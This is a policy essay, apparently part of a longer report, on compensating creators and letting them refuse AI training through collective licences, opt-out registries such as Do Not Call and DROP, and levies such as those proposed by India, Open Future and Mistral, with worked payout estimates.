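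Unfair rules for dividing money can do more harm than high costs. In Spain, some members of the music society SGAE earned large sums from music that television channels broadcast in the middle of the night to very few viewers. CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, expelled SGAE in 2019. Greece revoked the licence of its main music society, AEPI, in 2018 after an audit found serious mismanagement.

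VG Wort used to give publishers up to half of the levy income on their authors' works. Martin Vogel, a scholarly author, sued, and in 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled the practice unlawful. Members rarely have the money or patience for such a case. German law later allowed publishers a share again, but it now reserves at least two thirds for authors by default.

An EU directive of 2014 gives members of collective management organisations (CMOs) more protection. A CMO can require no more than six months' notice from members who want to leave. It must also publish an annual transparency report and normally pay members within nine months of the end of the financial year. Buyers may need protection too. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026) asks whether Nordic CMOs comply with the directive when they sell licences for uses that a copyright exception already permits.

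### Refusing everyone at once

Privacy and marketing offer a closer comparison for people who want to refuse AI training rather than be paid for it. The most popular tool is the US National Do Not Call Registry. Anyone can add a phone number online or by calling a free line, and it stays there. Telemarketers must check the registry and remove the listed numbers from their sales lists. A company that calls anyway risks a fine of more than $50,000 per call.

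The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted more than 10 million registrations in the first four days after it launched the National Do Not Call Registry in June 2003. By the end of September 2025 there were 258.5 million, though one person can register several numbers. Callers help fund the registry by paying for access to the list. In the 2025 financial year, 1,834 organisations paid $17.7 million.

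The registry does little to stop criminals, who ignore it, and does not cover political or charity calls. The FTC received around five million complaints about unwanted calls in 2021 and about 48% fewer in 2025, although the 2025 total was higher than in 2024. Call-blocking technology may also have contributed to the fall since 2021.

Without a general legal duty to comply, most websites didn't honour Do Not Track requests. From 2011, the main browsers offered a one-click setting that sent each website a short message, `DNT: 1`, asking it not to track the visitor. In a 2018 survey, about a quarter of American adults said they had used the setting. California required websites only to disclose how they responded to the requests.

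Microsoft also gave advertisers an excuse to ignore Do Not Track when it turned the setting on by default in Internet Explorer 10 in 2012. Advertising companies argued that the signal no longer expressed the user's choice. Lawenda cites research finding that such signals work only if recipients accept them as the user's choice. The World Wide Web Consortium closed its Do Not Track working group in 2019 without an agreed standard, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

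Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost the same. A browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1` to each site. But businesses covered by California's privacy law must treat this signal as a refusal to have personal data sold or shared. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to respond to the signal. Several other states have since made such signals binding.

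Tens of millions of people use browsers or extensions that can send the signal. A Californian law requires all browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027, which should bring in people who would never install an extension. Colorado's rules also address the problem that defaults caused for Do Not Track, by accepting a signal that is on by default if the user deliberately chose a browser marketed for its privacy.

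### One request to 600 data brokers

California's newest tool is a particularly good test of the value of one-step refusal, because Californians already had a right to the same result. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them. Californians have been able to ask each broker to delete their data since 2020, but before the tool they had to find and write to each one separately. About 150 of some 570 registered brokers said they had received no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. Writing to all 570 would take 95 hours at ten minutes each.

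The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026, replaces those requests with one. The form takes less than ten minutes and reaches more than 600 brokers, according to *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. The platform scrambles the person's details before sharing them. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the requests, compare them with their own records and delete any matches within 45 days.

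A broker must also keep a list of people who have asked for deletion so that it doesn't collect or sell their data again, as JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* explains. If a broker can't settle a deletion request, it must at least treat the request as an opt-out from the sale of the data. Brokers that fail to register or delete data face penalties of $200 a day, according to *California Launches DROP Centralized Data Deletion Tool for Residents* (Apostol, 2026).

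Registrations passed 300,000 by June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and 500,000 by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). The August figure is already far more than the old procedure could have attracted, but only slightly over 1% of the state's population. Do Not Call grew much faster, probably because sales calls prompt people to object, while hardly anyone notices a data broker. AI training is just as easy to miss, so an equally simple way to refuse it might also spread slowly.

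### What the working schemes share

Large numbers of people refused only where refusing was legally binding and took only one step. Do Not Call and California's DROP meet both conditions. Do Not Track was easy to use, but companies could ignore it. California's older deletion right was binding but took a lot of work to use.

| Mechanism | Can someone with few resources refuse? | Does that person get paid? |
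|---|---|---|
| Performing-rights society | Yes, by not joining or by leaving | Yes, if a member and someone reports the use |
| Mechanical Licensing Collective | No | Yes, once it matches the song to its owner |
| Norwegian Bookshelf | Yes, with one email per request | Sometimes directly, otherwise through an organisation |
| Private copying levy | No | Usually a small sum, through a CMO |
| British public lending right | No | Yes, usually less than £100 |
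| Do Not Call and DROP | Yes, in one step | No |
| Global Privacy Control | Yes, where the law makes it binding | No |
| Do Not Track | Only if the website cooperated | No |

Covering non-members normally requires legislation. American bars can pay for music without an unaffiliated band receiving any of the money, whereas Norway's Bookshelf agreement includes even authors who have never heard of Kopinor. But the law only entitles non-members to payment. Someone still has to find them, and the rules for unclaimed money determine how much reason the organisation has to look. Unpaid British lending right payments return to the fund after six years, and unclaimed Norwegian money goes to the member organisations, so both rules benefit people who are already in the system.

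The payer also has to be easy to identify. Levies fall on device importers rather than everyone who copies a song, and the British government, not borrowers, funds the lending payments. Those who must honour refusals have to be identifiable too. A regulator can enforce DROP only because brokers have to register.

A library records each loan, and a radio station can log each song. An AI developer can count how often it copied a drawing, but has no comparable record of how often the drawing influenced a model's output. Kopinor and the Australian scheme show that surveys, catalogue counts and lump sums can replace exact records. However, these methods tie payments less closely to individual creators. Money goes to categories of works or to organisations, and an illustrator may have to apply for a grant instead of receiving a royalty.

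Poor data also make a refusal harder to enforce. Someone on the Do Not Call list knows about a breach when a telemarketer calls, but someone who used DROP can't see whether a broker deleted her file. California addresses this through public supervision, requiring data brokers to undergo an independent audit every three years from 2028.

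## What collective schemes are proposed for AI training, and whom would they cover?

Collective management organisations (CMOs), governments, think tanks and at least one AI company have proposed collective schemes for AI training, such as voluntary licences, extended licences and compulsory payment. Rights holders who do nothing stay out of a voluntary licence and earn nothing from it. An extended licence would include them until they withdrew. Under compulsory payment they could not withdraw, but developers would owe money for using their work.

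### Voluntary licences

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences for copying published text in Britain. Its two members, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), agreed in April 2025 that the CLA should develop a generative AI licence, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The licence covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* explains that publishers opt in and developers pay a fee to get the texts from an online store. Authors deal with ALCS.

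Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK parliamentary committee that the agency wants its licence to serve creators who cannot yet get direct deals. But the licence covers only text, so it would not help the illustrator.

The CLA first planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025. CLA's *AI training licensing for businesses* now advertises it as the world's first voluntary collective licence for generative AI training. It is unclear whether anyone has bought it. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* puts all known revenue from licensing data for AI since 2023 at $3.2 billion. It discusses what collective licensing "could" do for publishers, but names no customer for the CLA licence and reports no income from it.

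STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters, launched what it called the first collective AI licence for music in September 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. GEMA had presented its own terms a year earlier, asking music generator companies for 30% of their net income plus a share of what the generated music later earns. GEMA has sued both OpenAI and the music generator company Suno.

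Licences for AI training from collective management organisations remain rare in the EU, according to a Council of the EU (2025) questionnaire to member states quoted by Wolters Kluwer. A developer that can rely on fair use or the text and data mining exception has little reason to buy one. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* calls it "at best, optimistic" to recommend voluntary licences without addressing this imbalance of power.

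The Dutch project GPT-NL trains a language model only on material it has permission to use, and shares revenue with the suppliers. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes this as a levy by contract. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, and the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make the system worth running, would not sign.

### Extended licences and missing mandates

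Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows extended licences, like Kopinor's with the Norwegian National Library, where asking each owner is impractical. The collective management organisation must treat non-members the same as members, publicise the licence and let any owner withdraw at any time. The licence is valid only in its own country, so a Finnish licence would not cover a developer that copies Finnish books in California.

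Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, discusses whether such licensing suits AI. One obstacle is that a CMO may lack its members' authority to license AI training. Article 12 requires the CMO to be representative both for the type of work and for the rights it licenses. Kopiosto, the Finnish CMO for text and pictures, could represent most writers for photocopying without having their authority to license AI training. If too few members have given that authority, the licence cannot be extended to non-members.

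Nordic CMOs also face the opposite complaint, that they sell permission buyers don't need. *Licensing works for AI* argues that developers clearly need permission to include protected works in a model's output, but not for copying that an exception covers. A company that trains on works whose rights holders haven't validly reserved their rights might therefore be paying a CMO for something it could do for free.

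The Nordic music collective management organisations (CMOs) argue in STIM's *Position on licensing of generative AI* that developing or commercialising any AI model requires a licence. They want to charge when a model is trained, when the service is provided and when the output is used, according to Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025). Their counterparts for text and images issued a shorter statement, Kopinor's *Three Principles for Responsible Generative AI*, which asks AI companies to comply with copyright law. But Kopiosto (2026) told the European Commission in June that rights holders still find it hard to enforce their rights.

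Rights holders who never joined a collective scheme may not learn that its licence covers them. Queen Mary University of London's *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a presentation on Swedish experience, lists poor information for rights holders among the practical problems.

### Bargaining together without breaking competition law

Publishers can also negotiate as a group without a law that extends the scheme to non-members. Nearly all Danish news publishers belong to DPCMO, a collective organisation they founded in 2021. It reached agreements with Google and Microsoft over search in 2023 and threatened to sue OpenAI in 2024. If all its members withheld their articles, a developer that wanted current Danish news would have few other sources. The same negotiators represent small local papers and the largest publishers in the group.

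But competitors who agree on a price usually break competition law. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits such agreements unless they bring benefits that consumers share. Article 102 prohibits a dominant organisation from abusing its position. Two Swedish television companies used it to challenge STIM, which charged them a percentage of their revenue. In 2008 the Court of Justice accepted such fees if they broadly matched how much music a channel used, unless STIM could measure use more precisely without disproportionate cost. A CMO that charged AI companies a share of revenue could face the same challenge.

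In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1979 that the blanket licences of ASCAP and BMI were not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because songwriters could still license their songs themselves. Collectives with non-exclusive terms, such as the Internet Licensing Collective, therefore face less antitrust risk, but those terms also weaken their bargaining power. A bill to let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms failed in two successive Congresses between 2021 and 2024.

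### India's mandatory licence

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed replacing bargaining with a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and no rights holder could opt out. Once a company earned money from its AI, it would pay a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue into a central pool, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money.

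Storyboard18's *India proposes landmark AI law* reports that the committee promised creators fair payment whether or not they belong to a collective management organisation. The collective would pass the money to one organisation for each class of works, which would pay the members and non-members who had registered works with it. The licence would cover everybody's work automatically, but to be paid, creators would need to know about the scheme and have the records to register their works.

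In its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation, at an Indian law school, doubts that these organisations could check who wrote so many works or avoid duplicate claims. It also objects that the licence would apply retroactively while the lawful-access condition would apply only in future, so a developer that had trained on pirated books could escape liability by paying the royalty.

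India's IT ministry supported the plan, partly because start-ups would pay nothing until they had commercial income. Storyboard18 also reports that the technology industry body Nasscom dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's. The committee had rejected that model because it considered an opt-out impractical unless AI companies had to disclose their training data.

The plan has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper within two months of the first, but by October 2026 it had not prepared one, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court gave India's first decision on whether training infringes copyright, in a case the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu call the decision a narrow escape for OpenAI in *Not Memory, Just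 Retrieval* (2026). Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court disagreed with the committee's paper and held that developing language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources.

OpenAI is contesting part of the ruling. It argued in November that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). If the court agrees, the mandatory licence could also fail to cover training abroad. The Cyril Shroff Centre had warned that developers would avoid the royalty by training their models elsewhere and then selling them in India.

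### Levies on model sales in Europe

Open Future's plan of 10 November 2026 closes that gap by attaching the payment to sales. Open Future submitted it to the European Commission's consultation on copyright as a basis for discussion. It would work as follows:

1. A company that sells access to an AI model in the EU pays a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single European fund. It owes the money wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model, provided that the training used publicly available content.
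2. In exchange, rights holders can no longer use Article 4 to reserve publicly available works from training.
3. The larger part of the fund goes to creators and other rights holders through CMOs. Authors and performers have a guaranteed share, and nobody can sign away the claim in a contract.
4. A fixed share goes to the "stewards" of public content, meaning libraries, archives and museums, open knowledge projects such as Wikipedia, and public service media.

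Researchers would pay nothing, and neither would developers who release a model under an open-source licence. Payment would start when somebody sells access to the model. The scheme would not cover retrieval or works behind a paywall or other access control, so the newspaper group could keep selling its closed archive and current news.

The illustrator would lose the reservation on her portfolio site but gain a claim on the fund. The community archive could do better, because it could receive money as a steward of its letters without owning their copyright. An earlier version of the proposal, Open Future's *Beyond AI and copyright*, would also have used the levy to build public AI systems, which the November version does not name as recipients.

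Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs on the plan. The plan leaves several points open, including how large each share would be, where to draw the line for open models, and how to count "deemed model access". The term presumably means a company's use of its own model inside another product, where no customer pays for the model separately.

In March, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called for a levy on AI companies. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, would pay a percentage of revenue. In return, the companies would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. An AFP report summarised in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators* gives the rate as 1.0% to 1.5%. Liora calculates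 that a company with €5 billion of European AI revenue would pay between €50 million and €75 million a year.

Mensch's fund would invest in new content and support the cultural sector, which sounds more like grants than royalties. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* points out that Mistral would benefit most from its own idea, and quotes critics who call it a "get out of jail free card". In Britain, *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes a stricter scheme that would let AI companies enter the market only if they paid and opened their records to audit.

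| Scheme | Does it cover people who do nothing? | Can a rights holder refuse? | Who pays? | How would small rights holders share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI licence | No | Yes, by staying out | Developers that choose to buy | Through PLS or ALCS, for text only |
| STIM and GEMA licences | No | Depends on the society's terms | Music AI companies that choose to buy | As members |
| Nordic extended licence | Yes, within one country | Yes, by withdrawing | Buyers of the licence | Through a CMO, often indirectly |
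| Danish joint bargaining | No | Yes, by not joining | Companies that sign a deal | According to the group's own rules |
| India's proposal | Yes | No | Companies that earn money from AI | By registering works |
| Open Future's plan | Yes, for public works | Only by restricting access | Companies that sell model access in the EU | Through a CMO, or as a steward |
| Mistral's levy | Yes, for accessible works | Apparently only by restricting access | Commercial AI providers in Europe | Through cultural funding |

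### Peukert's ranking

The economic case for compulsory payment comes mainly from Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee requested. Peukert compares four rules by the total benefit they bring to users, AI companies and creators. The model's starting point is a formula for how much users value AI:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

*D* is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The exponent γ sets how harmful it is to lack the rest. μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to keep the data current, capped at 1. The exponent *m* sets how much users care about fresh data.

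This example uses invented values of 1.5 for γ and 0.5 for *m*. The value of AI falls by 28% if developers can use only 80% of existing works, and by 11% if creators produce only 80% of the new works needed. Together, the two shortfalls reduce it by 36%.

An unpaid exception lets developers use all existing works but provides no money for new ones. An opt-out also provides no money for new works, and it makes some existing works unavailable. A licensing market pays creators but leaves out many works because finding and paying their owners costs too much. A statutory licence makes all works available and charges AI companies a royalty to fund new ones, ideally the lowest royalty that keeps the training data current.

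| Rule | Total benefit per year | What creators gain after paying for the extra works |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | $3 million |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Unpaid exception | $79.8 billion | No payment |
| Unpaid exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion | No payment |

The statutory licence ranks first overall, voluntary licensing second and the EU's present rule last. Creators, however, do far better under voluntary licensing. Under the statutory licence they receive about $2.2 billion and spend almost all of it on producing the extra works. Users gain the most, although Peukert expects them to bear most of the royalty's cost through higher prices. These results help explain why neither AI companies nor copyright owners favour the statutory licence, as Complete Music Update (2025) observed.

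Peukert's simulation implies that the best royalty is high, although Peukert calls it modest. It takes about half of all sales, giving creators $2.2 billion and leaving AI companies $2.3 billion. In the simulated licensing market, creators receive $32.2 billion and AI companies $1.3 billion, so creators get more than 95% of the total. No known licensing deal gives them close to that share, so voluntary licensing would probably cost users less than it does in the model.

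The simulated industry also has sales of only about $4.5 billion a year, less than OpenAI alone earned in 2025. With higher sales, a lower rate would raise the same amount, but a 1.5% levy would still need sales of about $147 billion to raise $2.2 billion. Peukert finds that setting the royalty too low does more harm than setting it slightly too high, which is a reason to be wary of Mistral's rate.

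The ranking also depends on whether payment leads people to create more. Peukert cites four studies of stock photo platforms, which found that contributions fell by roughly 20% when generative AI arrived or when a platform released its pictures for AI training. Stock photographers work for money, so bloggers and forum users may respond differently. It is also unclear how much gaps in the data matter, since Fan and colleagues' English models performed nearly as well when trained without the sites that refused.

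The model leaves out payment for past use. Paying for existing works cannot increase their number, so Peukert sees no economic reason to do it. A writer's claim that a company owes her for a book it has already copied is about fairness, which the model doesn't measure. Peukert cautions that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. High administrative costs or weak competition between AI companies could push the best royalty close to zero.

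### What a fund would pay each creator

The following split uses invented numbers and the structure of Open Future's plan. Suppose companies earn €10 billion a year from selling model access in the EU and the levy is 1.5%, the top of Mistral's range.

1. The fund collects €150 million.
2. Administration takes 10%, about what Kopinor spends, and leaves €135 million.
3. Stewards receive 30% of that, or €40.5 million. Creators and other rights holders receive €94.5 million.
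4. Half of the €94.5 million is the guaranteed share for authors and performers, which gives them €47.25 million.

If five million people claim equal shares, each gets €9.45. The result depends heavily on the rate and on the number of claimants.

| Levy rate | Total for authors and performers | Each of 500,000 claimants | Each of 5 million claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | €47.25 million | €94.50 | €9.45 |
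| 10% | €315 million | €630 | €63 |
| 50% | €1,575 million | €3,150 | €315 |

Under this split, five million people would receive only €630 each even if the levy took all €10 billion, so no rate could pay them €1,000 each. The Cyril Shroff Centre likewise objects that equal shares under India's plan would be too small to encourage anyone to create.

Payment per work would bring the illustrator little money. If the €47.25 million covered a billion works, each would earn just under five cents, and her 300 drawings would earn about €14. Checking her registration could easily cost more than that. The fund might therefore pay organisations instead, as Kopinor does with most of its money, and they could offer her a grant.

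The stewards' share would make more difference to each recipient, because fewer recipients would split it. If 10,000 institutions split the €40.5 million equally, the community archive would receive €4,050 a year, enough to pay for a good deal of scanning.

### Giving up the right to refuse

Compulsory payment offers nothing to people who object to AI training itself. Open Future replies that rights holders could still keep control by putting their work behind a paywall. That suits the newspaper group but not the illustrator, who finds clients by letting strangers see her drawings.

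The Cyril Shroff Centre expects rights holders to rush to put their work behind paywalls, leaving the public with less to read. It suggests letting them opt out of the paid licence. Those who opted out would give up their royalties, so fewer would do so than under the EU's unpaid exception. This would be a better compromise than removing the right to refuse altogether, although royalties of nine euros a year would persuade hardly anyone to stay in.

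Peukert goes further and argues that people who refuse ignore the harm to everyone who uses AI. This is a sound argument about total benefit if the missing works matter, but many people regard consent as a right that doesn't depend on the total. Rights holders who can refuse effectively now, as the newspaper group can across its own sites, would lose the most under compulsory payment. Those who can't would gain something, like the illustrator, whose reservation covered only one of the four copies of her fox.

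### One price for everything

In its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament opposed any global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Unlike a flat rate, a percentage of revenue grows with the industry, but it still sets the same price for investigative reporting and product descriptions.

The fund could give more weight to some kinds of work when it divides the money, as CMOs already do with the help of surveys. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and the Cyril Shroff Centre fears that valuing works would be subjective and biased. Open Future's plan reduces the problem by leaving paywalled works and retrieval to ordinary contracts. Publishers could then still charge more for what AI companies want most, but a freelance reporter whose best work is free to read would have to rely on the fund.

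### People without a CMO

Someone who writes a blog, answers questions on Reddit or publishes free software usually owns the copyright but belongs to no CMO, so a levy that ran entirely through CMOs might never pay them. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises India's plan because the money would go to registered rights holders and not to the wider stock of shared knowledge.

The stewards' share would support Wikipedia without anyone having to work out what each volunteer had written. It would not reach bloggers, who have no steward, or Reddit users, whose posts the company already sells. To cover them, a scheme would have to accept individual claims, but few people would fill in a form for a few euros.

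### Money leaving small countries

If the fund divided its money according to the text used in training, much of it would go to owners of English-language works, many of whom are outside the EU. Users in Estonia would pay slightly more for AI, but Estonian writers might receive little of the money. The EU would have to check its treaty obligations before paying only Europeans, because the Berne Convention generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland could not deny performers from outside Europe a similar right to payment, because only the EU legislature could impose such a limit.

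A grant fund avoids much of this difficulty, and Mensch proposes spending the money on European culture. Open Future's fixed share for stewards could have a similar effect if every country's libraries and broadcasters received part of it. Peukert adds that royalties for European works would help keep small languages in the training data, which their speakers value even when the AI company is American.

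### Open models

Charging a percentage of revenue can burden a company that has sales but no profit, and the Cyril Shroff Centre criticises India's plan for having no minimum revenue threshold. Open Future's exemption would protect a public project such as Apertus when it gives its model away, but a start-up that charged customers to use the same model on its servers would have to pay. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both release some models openly and sell access to other models, so how the EU defined the exemption would matter a great deal to them.

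Peukert proposes letting researchers train freely and charging a levy later if someone makes money from the results. This works when a model becomes a product, but some models compete with creators without earning anything. Under Open Future's plan, a developer could train a free image generator on the illustrator's public drawings despite her objection. No payment to the fund would be due unless someone sold access to the generator, even if her clients used it instead of hiring her.
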